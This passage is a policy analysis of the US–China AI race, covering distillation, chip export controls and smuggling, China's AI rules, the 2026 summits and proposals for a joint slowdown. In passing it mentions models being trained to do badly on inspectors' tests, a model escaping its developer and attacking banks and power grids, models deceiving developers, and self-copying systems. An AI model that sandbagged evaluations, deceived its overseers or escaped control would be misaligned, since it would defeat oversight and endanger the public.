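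A broad law against distillation could do a lot of damage in the United States. Training on another model's outputs is a standard technique, and academics at Stanford and Berkeley used OpenAI's models this way to build two early research models, Alpaca and Vicuna. *The Distillation Panic* (bayesiansapien, 2026) summarizes Lambert's complaint that the phrase "distillation attacks" confuses this ordinary practice with fraud. Lambert worries that the resulting bills will hit American companies that build on Chinese models. Sequoia Capital, which invests in AI companies, notes that a Western developer may legally train on the outputs of a Chinese open model, while OpenAI and Anthropic forbid competitors to train on theirs. The restrictions, which were meant to keep China dependent on America, may therefore be making some American start-ups rely on Chinese models.

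Closing off AI research has opponents in both countries. In July, 25 companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM signed a letter urging Congress not to restrict open models prematurely, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Xiao warns in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* that barriers raised in the name of national security could stifle AI development around the world. Several of the companies make money from open models, and Chinese developers benefit from access to American ones. But published research and open models also help people outside the race, including safety researchers who need to examine models' internals.

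The restrictions may also become less effective over time. Fudan University expects them to leave Chinese developers short of good training data at first, then push them to do more research of their own. CEPA thinks China will reach advanced AI anyway, probably within a handful of years. In the model, this would raise a, and the lead is very sensitive to a when the leader is slow. With the leader at half speed and k at a third, the capability gap is 3.6 months. If a rises from 0.4 to 0.45, the gap falls to 1.8 months, and if a reaches 0.5, the lead disappears. Blocking spillovers could therefore protect an American slowdown for a year or two, but probably not for the many years that Lifland thinks alignment will take.

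## Can export controls slow China while the United States keeps its pace?

Export controls can slow China without slowing the United States, but most of them take years to have much effect, and Chinese companies have found ways around them. Defenses against distillation reduce what Chinese developers learn from American models, while controls on computing reduce the progress those developers can make by themselves, which is the term a in the catch-up model. Controls help a country most if it also plans to slow down. Cutting a from 0.4 to 0.3 lengthens the lead from 7.2 months to 8.4 if the leader runs at full speed, and from 2.4 months to 4.8 if it runs at half speed.

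### Chips, machines, memory and rented computing

Washington restricts finished AI chips, the machines that make them, the memory they need, and access to American chips in other countries.

The limits on finished chips are based on performance, and the first limits were easy to get around. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that officials underestimated how much Chinese developers could do with large numbers of weaker chips. Officials also limited how fast chips could exchange data, but manufacturers could avoid this limit by selling chips with adjustable speeds. Nvidia designed two slower chips, the H800 and the H20, to fall just under successive limits. A sales ban also leaves China with the chips it already owns.

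A ban on chipmaking machines takes even longer to have an effect. The most advanced chip factories use extreme ultraviolet machines to print circuits, and China cannot buy them. But Chinese factories already had older machines, and in September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometer processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. The American controls were supposed to hold China at 14 or 16 nanometers. A ban on new machines mostly affects factories that China would have opened years later, unless suppliers also stop repairing the machines China already has.

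AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply them with data at the speed they need. China cannot yet make this memory in large quantities. A ban on memory exports can therefore leave Chinese companies with processors they can't use, but only after their stockpiles of memory run out.

Restrictions on renting chips to Chinese customers can work within months, because the chips are outside China and the data center's owner can stop serving those customers.

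### Four years of reversals

On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration announced its first controls, which stopped Nvidia, AMD and other American designers from selling their best AI chips to China (CSIS, *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*). It tightened the limits in October 2023. CNAS, another Washington think tank, noted that year that the government had still not dealt with cloud computing, and the government took three more years to do so (CNAS 2023). In December 2024, the administration also restricted high-bandwidth memory and added 140 organizations in four Asian countries to the Entity List (CSIS, *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*).

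Days before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, published the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule, formally titled *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), would have required licenses to export advanced chips almost everywhere. It also placed the first controls on the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models. The bureau never enforced the rule under Trump.

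Trump's policy on Nvidia changed several times. In April 2025 his administration began requiring a license for the H20, which halted sales, and in July it agreed to grant licenses. Trump discussed chips with Xi at a summit that October. In December he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds, as ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) recounts.

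The United States tightened its policy again in November 2026, after a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. On November 16 the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access that took effect three days later. Unusually, the department announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed Commerce to issue it.

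### The rules in December 2026

A rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on January 15 governs direct chip sales to China. It moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial, under which the government normally refuses a license, to case-by-case review. The exporter must show that American customers will not wait longer for chips, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips before export. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received. More powerful chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell line, remain off limits.

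The November rule covers data centers anywhere in the world that supply "significant" computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. It controls the chips because Commerce's authority over cloud services is less certain. In January the House passed a bill to settle that authority, but it has not become law. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes the bill.

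The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of how much arithmetic chips can do. An H200 is rated at about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H200s. Linked data centers count as one. Chinese companies would need more than 1,300 separate data centers to rent the equivalent of a million H200s without a license, and a million is roughly what ServerNews estimated for 2026.

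Data centers already above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, to get a license. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security promises to consider each application individually, so the rule is not a complete ban. It exempts systems that recommend products or videos, although the same chips can train language models.

Exporters now also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion. American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). The rule also formally abolished the Diffusion Rule, including its control on exporting trained model parameters, so Washington gave up a legal tool for limiting the spread of finished models.

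In *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) expects Congress to pass two more export controls by the end of the year. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would stop the Dutch company ASML from selling China any of its immersion lithography machines, the most advanced chipmaking tools that Chinese companies can still buy.

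### How many chips get through?

China has far less compute than it could buy in an open market. The American advantage in compute is now about seven to one. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a study that puts it at 11 to one if Washington closes the remaining gaps in the controls, while Scott Alexander cites two to one if the United States allows large-scale chip sales. These figures come from different methods, but they differ enough to suggest that the controls make a real difference.

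China's own production would not have filled the gap. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* estimates that in 2024 Huawei made about 200,000 of its main AI chips, while Nvidia legally delivered roughly a million AI chips to China, most of them slowed-down versions.

Chinese executives also describe the shortage as serious. Anthropic quotes one, at a large cloud company it does not name, as calling the effect of access to restricted American chips "huge, really huge". Anthropic has a stake in the policy and chose the quotation, but Moonshot and Zhipu executives have made similar complaints in public. Chinese companies might exaggerate a shortage to get subsidies or looser rules, but they also have reason to play it down, since it could frighten investors and customers.

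Smuggling eases the shortage. CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, though the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s had reached China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is roughly a third of China's compute. Court cases and news investigations account for nearly 300,000, so the low end would be right only if almost no smuggling went undetected.

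Trade records also suggest that restricted chips are reaching China. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. The nonprofit C4ADS (2026), which investigates illicit trade, reported in September that restricted chips were still reaching China.

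Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, first publicly acknowledged any of this when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said, as quoted in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law.

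Huang's admission confirms that chips are smuggled but doesn't establish how many. McGuire says the most important purpose of the hearings was to find out that number, and that Huang could not or would not give it. The high end of Epoch's range is still more than five times the low end.

McGuire also describes how weak the checks were. Megaspeed ended 2023 with only $33 million in assets, then bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. It needed no license because on paper it was a Singapore company. Nvidia put it on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but it reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. The November rule now requires licenses for Singapore, but Chinese-owned companies in the United States can still buy AI chips without a license.

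### What would better enforcement add to the lead?

Parrack's estimate that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast implies that research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. We can use this to convert a change in chip supply into months of progress. Suppose China's compute doubles every year, a third of its new chips each year are smuggled, and Washington stops all smuggling from tomorrow. Suppose also that the two countries would otherwise advance at the same pace, and ignore what China learns from American models.

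| Year after smuggling stops | China's compute at year's end, with smuggling | Without smuggling | Shortfall | Lead gained during the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 1.7 | 17% | 0.6 months |
| Second | 4.0 | 3.0 | 25% | 1.4 months |
| Third | 8.0 | 5.7 | 29% | 1.8 months |

Perfect enforcement of export controls would add little to the US lead at first, because China would keep the chips that smugglers have already delivered. After three years it would add nearly four months, about as much as Amodei's proposed waiting period would eventually use up.

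Ending remote access would work faster. If rented chips supply a quarter of China's compute, as the Institute for Progress estimates, losing all of them would immediately slow Chinese research by 13% and add 1.6 months to the lead in the first year. Stopping both smuggling and renting would add about five months over two years. In practice, enforcement will achieve less, because the Commerce Department can license data centers and smugglers can find new routes.

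### Training, serving users and research

A chip shortage affects some of a developer's work more than the rest. CNAS estimates that smuggled chips provided about 10% of the compute China acquired for training in 2024 and about 6% of the compute for running models (inference).

Training depends heavily on arithmetic. When a model writes an answer, its chips must repeatedly read its parameters from memory, so memory speed often matters more. A chip with fast memory but weak arithmetic can therefore serve customers well even if it is a poor choice for training. The January rule caps both the processing performance and the memory speed of the chips that exporters may ask to sell.

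A company with too few chips may still complete one large training run by postponing experiments or serving fewer customers, and then release a model that makes the shortage look harmless. But it will later have less money for chips because it served fewer customers, and fewer improvements for its next model because it ran fewer experiments. Export controls therefore probably slow Chinese research more than any single release suggests.

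Anthropic argues that this effect will grow as AI models do more of the research. Shortages push Chinese developers to find more efficient methods, but they need compute to run the experiments that lead to such methods.

Export controls have mixed effects on public safety. Limits on training and research delay the most dangerous new abilities in China. Limits on serving users mainly reduce how widely Chinese companies can offer existing abilities, and may encourage them to publish their models so that customers supply the computing themselves.

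### Anthropic's two scenarios

*2028*, which Anthropic published in May 2026, describes two futures. In one, the United States blocks chip smuggling, remote access and distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. In the other, it does not block them, and Chinese developers stay only a few months behind. They then overtake democracies in practice by adopting AI faster in the economy and the armed forces.

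By the rough estimate above, ending smuggling and remote access would extend a seven-month US lead to about 12 months by the end of 2028, the bottom of Anthropic's range. The lead would reach the upper half of that range only if Washington also ended most distillation or automated research multiplied the American advantage in compute. The forecast could come true, but only if nearly everything goes well.

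Anthropic also expects a large lead to make AI safer, because a close race leaves little time for safety checks, as Amodei argued in 2025. It thinks talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed when the United States has "a large capabilities advantage", because Beijing would then have more reason to bargain.

Jeffrey Ding, whose theory of technological diffusion emphasizes adoption over invention, answered in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his newsletter, ChinAI. He questions seven assumptions, starting with the deadline for transformative AI. In January 2025 Amodei expected it in 2026 or 2027, and by May 2026 Anthropic had moved the date to 2028. Ding has heard people predict AGI within two years since he entered the field in 2017.

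The date when AI changes the balance of power matters because the benefits of controls come early and many of the drawbacks come late. If the change comes within two years, a Chinese chip industry that becomes independent in the 2030s will be too late to affect the outcome. If it takes ten years or more, controls may give China a reason to build that industry in time, which would also make later controls ineffective. Ding accepts that AI that improves itself could spread faster than electricity did, but expects companies and armies to need years to reorganize around it. This is a good objection to Anthropic's claim that an army could deploy a new ability within weeks, but a weaker one to the fear of losing control of a model, because that could happen inside the company that built it.

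Ding also doubts that China would win at adoption, since Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. Ding does not see two separate national technologies, one democratic and one authoritarian. For example, the American start-up Perplexity offers its subscribers Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

Ding is not convinced that a large American lead produces better safety outcomes, and quotes *Racing to the Precipice* in support. But the quoted passage is about the number of teams in a race, and in that paper's model a larger lead always makes the race safer. Stafford and colleagues would support Ding's point better, because in their model a follower that falls further behind may gamble on technology it doesn't understand.

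### Does selling chips keep China dependent?

Nvidia, David Sacks and other supporters of chip sales argue nearly the opposite of what Anthropic does. They say a Chinese developer that can buy Nvidia chips writes its software for them and buys fewer from Huawei. Huawei then earns less and gets less feedback from customers, and China stays dependent on a supplier that Washington can influence. A ban gives every Chinese company a reason to make Huawei's chips work. CSIS's *Export Controls* partly agrees. It says earlier sales delayed China's efforts to develop its own technology for some years, but may also have provided what China needed to develop it.

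For now, a lack of chipmaking machines and memory seems to limit Huawei more than the lack of customers that the argument assumes. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, losing Nvidia as a competitor won't let it make more. Beijing was also funding a domestic chip industry years before October 2022, through its Made in China 2025 plan and a national investment fund. The cloud executive whom Anthropic quotes dismissed the idea that American imports would slow China's efforts to become self-sufficient.

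China's dependence on American chips is useful to the United States only if Washington is prepared to cut off the supply, and by then China will already have used the chips it bought. Selling chips therefore speeds China up now in exchange for possibly slowing it later. That could be sensible for someone who expects the contest to last decades, but it makes little sense for anyone who believes, as Amodei does, that the next few years are the dangerous ones.

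Selling China older chips while restricting its access to chipmaking machines, as the United States did for much of 2026, is a compromise between the two positions. Huawei faces a strong competitor and lacks the tools to catch up, but the chip sales still add to China's compute.

Supporters of chip sales to China have been losing in Congress. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, opened its December hearing by saying that the race is "not simply about market share", and Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang of endangering national security for profit (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

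### Do controls make cooperation harder?

Ding warns that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation on safety, and that this would be especially damaging if an agreement relied on devices inside chips to check compliance. Beijing is unlikely to welcome such devices from a government trying to deny it chips. Ding accepts that the controls might still be worth it, but wants Anthropic to acknowledge the harm to cooperation.

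Anthropic would answer that a stronger position gives Washington something to trade. Both effects are plausible, and there is little evidence on which is larger. The controls have not stopped the two presidents from meeting. Trump left for Asia the day the Commerce Department issued the remote-access rule, expecting to see Xi for the third time that year.

Diplomacy has more clearly weakened the controls. Trump allowed H200 sales two months after his 2025 summit with Xi. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that he also suggested Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, may have held back restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

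Washington can use export controls to bargain for safety only if it asks for something related to safety in return for relaxing them. When it relaxed the controls on the H200 chip, it asked for a quarter of the sales revenue. The January rule also sets conditions on supply, security and customer screening, but none on how Chinese developers test or restrain their models.

### Has anyone spent the time on safety?

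The controls have probably lengthened the American lead by some months since 2022. Nobody can say how many, because we don't know how fast China would have advanced if it could have bought all the chips it wanted. The large difference in compute, the complaints of Chinese developers and the money smugglers are willing to risk all suggest the effect is substantial.

The government has not used those months to slow American development. Sullivan wanted the lead to be as large as possible, and slowing down would have reduced it. The Commerce Department justified even the January easing as a way to secure the benefits of American leadership in AI, while the White House was removing rules so that companies could move faster. The gap between the countries may have grown, but American researchers had no more time to examine each new model.

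Companies have done slightly more to use the lead for safety. Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview, giving selected organizations a two-month head start in repairing their software. Firefox's developers fixed more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. The head start would have been impossible if an equally capable Chinese model had been available for anyone to download. But Anthropic limited only the release and continued its research on more capable models.

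In the autumn Anthropic began to slow its research as well. Its 14-day waiting period and its delay to one training run are the clearest cases so far of a developer using the extra time that a national lead provides. Anthropic could hardly go much further alone, because export controls hold back its Chinese competitors but not OpenAI or Google.

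## Would China slow down too?

China already regulates its AI developers, in some respects more strictly than the United States does, but Beijing has shown no sign of wanting to slow their research. Whether it would join a slowdown depends on what it wants from AI, how dangerous it thinks AI is, and whether it expects to catch up.

### What Beijing wants from AI

Alvin Wang Graylin rejects the idea that China would keep racing if the United States slowed down. He says that perhaps only one or two Chinese developers share Silicon Valley's belief that AGI is worth betting everything on. The government's AI Plus plan instead rewards companies for using good-enough AI in factories, hospitals and schools.

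Spending offers some support for this. Graylin estimates that the United States spends over $1 trillion a year on AI, 12 to 20 times China's $50 billion to $80 billion. A government that expected the first superintelligence to settle the balance of power would probably try to spend more. But Chinese companies can't buy all the chips they want, which may also explain the low spending. Both explanations may be partly true, as Brookings suggests, but they have different implications for a slowdown. If China is behind at the frontier by choice, it would give up little by accepting a limit on frontier models. If only a shortage of chips holds it back, it will speed up as soon as it gets more.

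Graylin says China's open-weight releases were not part of a national plan. Officials paid little attention to DeepSeek until its success in early 2025, and then reprimanded its founder, Liang Wenfeng, for giving away such a good model. They changed their minds when the rest of the world admired it. Other companies followed because outsiders improve open models for free. People have published about 200,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen, for example. ByteDance and Tencent, which have profitable businesses to protect, keep some or all of their models closed.

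Self-reliance in chips is a much older government goal. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying on November 20 that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips "as they try to build out their own chip stack". If he is right about the reason, China is giving up some speed now to be independent later, which would be odd if it were racing to build superintelligence. But Bessent was defending the administration's chip policy, and the conditions Washington attached to H200 sales may also have deterred buyers.

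Graylin mentions a Chinese food delivery company that trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on 50,000 Huawei chips and no American ones. This shows that Chinese chips can train a large model, but it doesn't show that Huawei can make enough of them for the whole industry.

There is also evidence that some of China's best developers are racing toward the same goal as the Americans. Liang said in a 2024 interview with the Chinese business outlet 36Kr that DeepSeek's goal was AGI, and Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, described a path to superintelligence at the company's annual conference in 2025. Even if Graylin is right that such companies are a minority, they would still matter, because one company is enough to build a dangerous model.

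A follower can also reach superintelligence without aiming for it. If Chinese developers keep matching American models about seven months later, they will reach each dangerous ability with the same delay, whatever their government's priorities. Beijing's goals are therefore better evidence of how much it would mind a slowdown than of how fast China will move without one.

### The rules Chinese developers already follow

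American opponents of regulation often assume that China leaves its developers alone. Graylin says that it regulates AI more than Europe does, and that it began three or four years ago, while some of the main requirements of the European Union's AI Act will not apply until December 2027. He describes rules at several stages:

- **Training data and labels.** Developers have to account for where their data came from and label deepfakes and other AI-generated material.
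- **Release.** The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, checks models for safety and for their political messages before the public can use them.
- **Design.** Companies may not make addictive products, and the government restricts chatbots that act as virtual girlfriends or boyfriends.
- **Harm.** Developers are liable for damage their models do to society, which gives them a reason to police themselves.

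The regulator has checked 700 to 800 models, or three to five a week. Graylin concludes that regulation "really hasn't slowed them down that much" and has probably made Chinese society a little safer.

He gives no measurements, but Epoch AI's record of the gap is consistent with his view. China's main regulation on generative AI took effect in 2023, and the country's lag has not clearly grown since then. This is weak evidence, because chip shortages lengthened the lag and distillation shortened it over the same years, so nobody knows how far behind Chinese companies would be without the rules.

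The design of the rules helps explain why they have slowed China so little. The 2023 regulation covers services that companies offer to the public in mainland China, but exempts models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public. A developer can therefore use an unapproved model to help build the next one, which Amodei's waiting period would prevent. China's experience suggests that the United States could check models before release without losing much of its lead. It provides almost no evidence of how much a limit on research would slow development, because China has never imposed one.

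Many of the checks also don't address the dangers debated in the United States. A model that avoids forbidden political topics may still be able to hack a power grid or deceive its developers.

The system does give Beijing a tool that Washington lacks. The regulator already approves every public model, so it could also require tests for dangerous abilities, and Chinese companies are used to obeying it. The government also intervenes in how businesses use AI. Rapley (2026) writes in *America and China are stuck in different AI races* that it has pressed employers to slow job losses. If Xi decided to slow the industry down, he could probably do it sooner than Congress could.

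### How China answered the slowdown debate

China's Foreign Ministry responded to the American debate on September 14, two days after Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Chen reports in the state newspaper Global Times that ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called for open and inclusive AI development. Guo did not say whether China would accept a slower pace.

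Two days later, the same newspaper ran Qi (2026), *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, in which Chinese experts argued that Amodei and his opponents in Washington wanted the same thing. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, said the government wanted to preserve American dominance, while companies were calling for a slowdown because Chinese models were improving so quickly. The companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running," he said. Li Yong, a researcher at a trade association, called the risk of runaway AI an excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming advantage.

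These experts have a point about relative speed. Amodei wants democracies to slow down only as much as they can without losing their lead, and he asks for tighter export controls in the same essay. Trump also wants to keep the lead. To Beijing, both look like plans to keep China in second place. But the two men want opposite things for absolute speed, which the article hardly discusses. Ma's prediction that no company would really slow down was also slightly wrong. Anthropic has since adopted its 14-day waiting period and delayed a training run, although neither has slowed the company much.

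Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University, made a more careful objection in Chen's article. He accepted that AI needs common rules, but said governance must not become a tool to "lock in existing technological advantages". That leaves room for an agreement that would not make China's current position permanent.

A state newspaper chooses experts who support the government's position, and the ones quoted here specialize in telecoms, trade and American politics, not AI safety. Some of China's leading computer scientists have gone much further. At a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University joined Yoshua Bengio and other Western researchers in proposing red lines for AI, including that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. This is close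 to the form of recursive self-improvement that Amodei wants to ban. Scientists don't make Chinese policy, but Beijing could adopt that limit without seeming to borrow it from an American company.

Researchers at Chinese universities have also been fairly hopeful about working with the United States. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising.

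### What the September summit produced

The two presidents had agreed at that May meeting to start talks on AI between their governments, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* from Tsinghua University's CISS. On September 20, four days before Xi came to the White House, Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for the two governments to warn each other about AI incidents. He kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026).

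Trump lowered expectations on the morning of the summit. He posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also" (Stan, 2026, *'Always under human control'*).

The White House published the results late the next day. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its fact sheet, which lists two on AI:

- a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another meeting due by November
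- a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", which some people compared to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow

Neither the summit nor the hotline limits how fast anyone may develop AI. The summit ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents were serious enough to report over the hotline or what each side would have to tell the other.

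The Chinese account of the talks has a different emphasis. According to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Xi said the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", which sounds like a complaint about export controls. He also wanted them to continue their dialogue, prevent the misuse of AI together and keep it under human control. *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, does not mention the hotline, though it came out before the American fact sheet. The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026) reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi later said the presidents had agreed to make good use of their "dialogue mechanisms" on AI.

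Trump's description of China's position was partly right. Xi wanted more cooperation on safety than Trump did, but neither government reported that Xi asked for slower development.

### From Washington to Shenzhen

On November 10, Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before companies deploy them and how to keep people in charge of them (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). Over the next week, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to American chips in overseas data centers. A week after Bessent's remarks, it was still unclear who would staff the hotline or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

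Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed global rules that might stifle AI. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks, but the Chinese account of their meeting describes no specific way to do so (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

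Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed more specifically that people must always take part in decisions about major military operations. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports only Xi's general remark that AI should remain under human control. Beijing may have chosen not to publicize the agreement, or Bessent may have read too much into Xi's remark. Either way, the promise concerns military use of AI and doesn't limit how fast companies improve it. Bessent also said that competition over AI would not affect the agreement, and that American developers needed to keep their lead to defend against cyberattacks that use Chinese models.

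The hotline could still affect the pace of development indirectly. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a follower with little chance of winning an ordinary race will pause only if it fears losing control much more than the leader does. Chinese companies are several months behind, so American ones will probably meet each new danger first. A detailed warning from Washington could show Beijing that the danger is real before a Chinese model has caused any harm.

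But Chinese officials would have to believe the warning. Those who think Americans exaggerate the risks to hold China back will suspect a trick, particularly if the US president has called those risks a hoax. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that experts see shared weaknesses in cybersecurity as a promising area for cooperation, and mistrust as one of the main obstacles.

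### Would a follower agree to stay second?

China has good reasons to fear uncontrolled AI. A model that escaped from an American company could attack Chinese banks and power grids as easily as American ones. The Communist Party also has an unusually strong interest in control, and Rapley says Beijing worries about threats to cybersecurity and to political and social stability.

None of this requires China to slow down. From Beijing's point of view, the safest course might be for the Americans to slow down alone, since their models are closer to the danger and China would catch up in the meantime. Rapley thinks Xi would tell Trump roughly that if American AI is getting out of control, the Americans should do something about it. AI that improves itself doesn't yet seem imminent in China, so the risk probably feels more distant there.

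That position makes sense only while China is well behind. As Chinese companies get closer to the frontier, any model that escapes is more likely to be theirs. A pause by the United States alone would let them catch up sooner. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's model of companies, the follower races until it catches up with the leader, and then both slow down.

How much China would lose by agreeing sooner depends on how it expects the US lead to change. Suppose the lead is seven months and a proposed joint slowdown would keep it there for two years. If the US expects its lead to grow to 12 months without a deal, signing means giving up five months of expected lead. If China expects to catch up without a deal, signing means staying seven months behind. Each government then thinks the deal favors the other, and will sign only if it fears AI enough to accept the loss. At most one of these forecasts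 can be right, and if it is the American one, a deal would leave China five months closer to the US than it would be without one.

Chinese state media say Washington wanted talks on AI because it feared that China was gaining an advantage, and Chinese commentators generally agree that more American restrictions will only make China more self-sufficient, according to Asia Times (2026). Qi's article repeats Stanford's figure of 2.7% for the gap between the two countries' best models. But Tang Jie, who builds such models at Zhipu, has warned that the gap may actually be growing. If Xi believes developers like Tang, a fixed gap of seven months could look attractive, especially if AI has begun to speed up American research.

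A joint slowdown at the frontier would also shift the competition to areas where China is strong. Companies in both countries would have more time to apply existing models, and China has more new power plants and industrial robots to use with them. If Beijing is sincere about the aim of AI Plus, it would give up less of what it wants than Washington would. American officials who believe that whoever spreads AI fastest will win might then be the ones reluctant to slow down.

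The strongest reason for China to refuse is that it would probably have to slow down with export controls still in force. In Amodei's plan the controls get tighter while the United States slows down, and China could reasonably doubt that they would ever end. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) judged that one of Beijing's aims in the May talks was to head off new tariffs and export controls. Relief from export controls is the obvious thing for China to ask for in return for a slowdown, but granting it would be risky for Washington, because more chips would let China move faster if the agreement broke down.

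China's willingness to slow down is untested because the Trump administration has not publicly proposed a joint slowdown for Beijing to accept or refuse. While Trump rejects international rules, Xi can call for cooperation on safety without giving anything up, and Trump can say that China doesn't want to slow down either. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December and that the trade truce between their countries runs out on January 10, 2027.

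## Could an agreement slow both countries and keep the gap?

An agreement that slowed the United States and China in the same proportion would keep the gap between them, but China would have to promise to stay second. The most detailed proposals of 2025 and 2026 would instead set the same limit for both countries, which would let China catch up before it had to slow down.

### A gap, a ratio or a ceiling

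Negotiators could try to keep the capability gap constant, but inspectors would have to test both countries' unreleased models, and a developer could train its models to do badly on the tests. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would prefer to limit what models can do, but they propose limiting compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. An agreement could cut both countries' compute by the same proportion or set the same maximum for both, with very different results.

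Suppose the United States has seven units of research compute and China has one, and the United States is seven months ahead. Both advance at the same pace for now, because China makes up for having less compute by learning from American models. Suppose also that research speed grows with the square root of compute, the rough rule used in the export control estimates. The table shows each country's position after two years, in months of normal progress from where China is today.

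| Agreement | United States | China | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 24 | 7 |
| Each cuts its research compute to a quarter | 19 | 12 | 7 |
| Each may use one unit of research compute | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Neither may pass the present American level | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| A common ceiling starts at the present American level and rises at half the normal pace | 19 | 19 | 0 |

Cutting both countries to a quarter halves both speeds and keeps the American lead. A limit of one unit each doesn't slow China at first, but it slows the United States to 38% of its normal pace. China catches up after about 11 months, and then moves at the American pace because it no longer has a leader to learn from. It catches up after seven months under the fixed ceiling and after 14 months under the rising one.

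Until that moment only the United States has slowed down, so a common ceiling begins as a unilateral slowdown plus a Chinese promise to stop at the same level. The promise still matters, because without it, if the United States ran at half speed for two years, China would finish five months ahead instead of level.

Negotiators could also settle on something in between. If the United States slowed to half its normal pace and China to three-quarters, the US lead would shrink from seven months to four months after one year and to one month after two years.

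### Battleships at five to three

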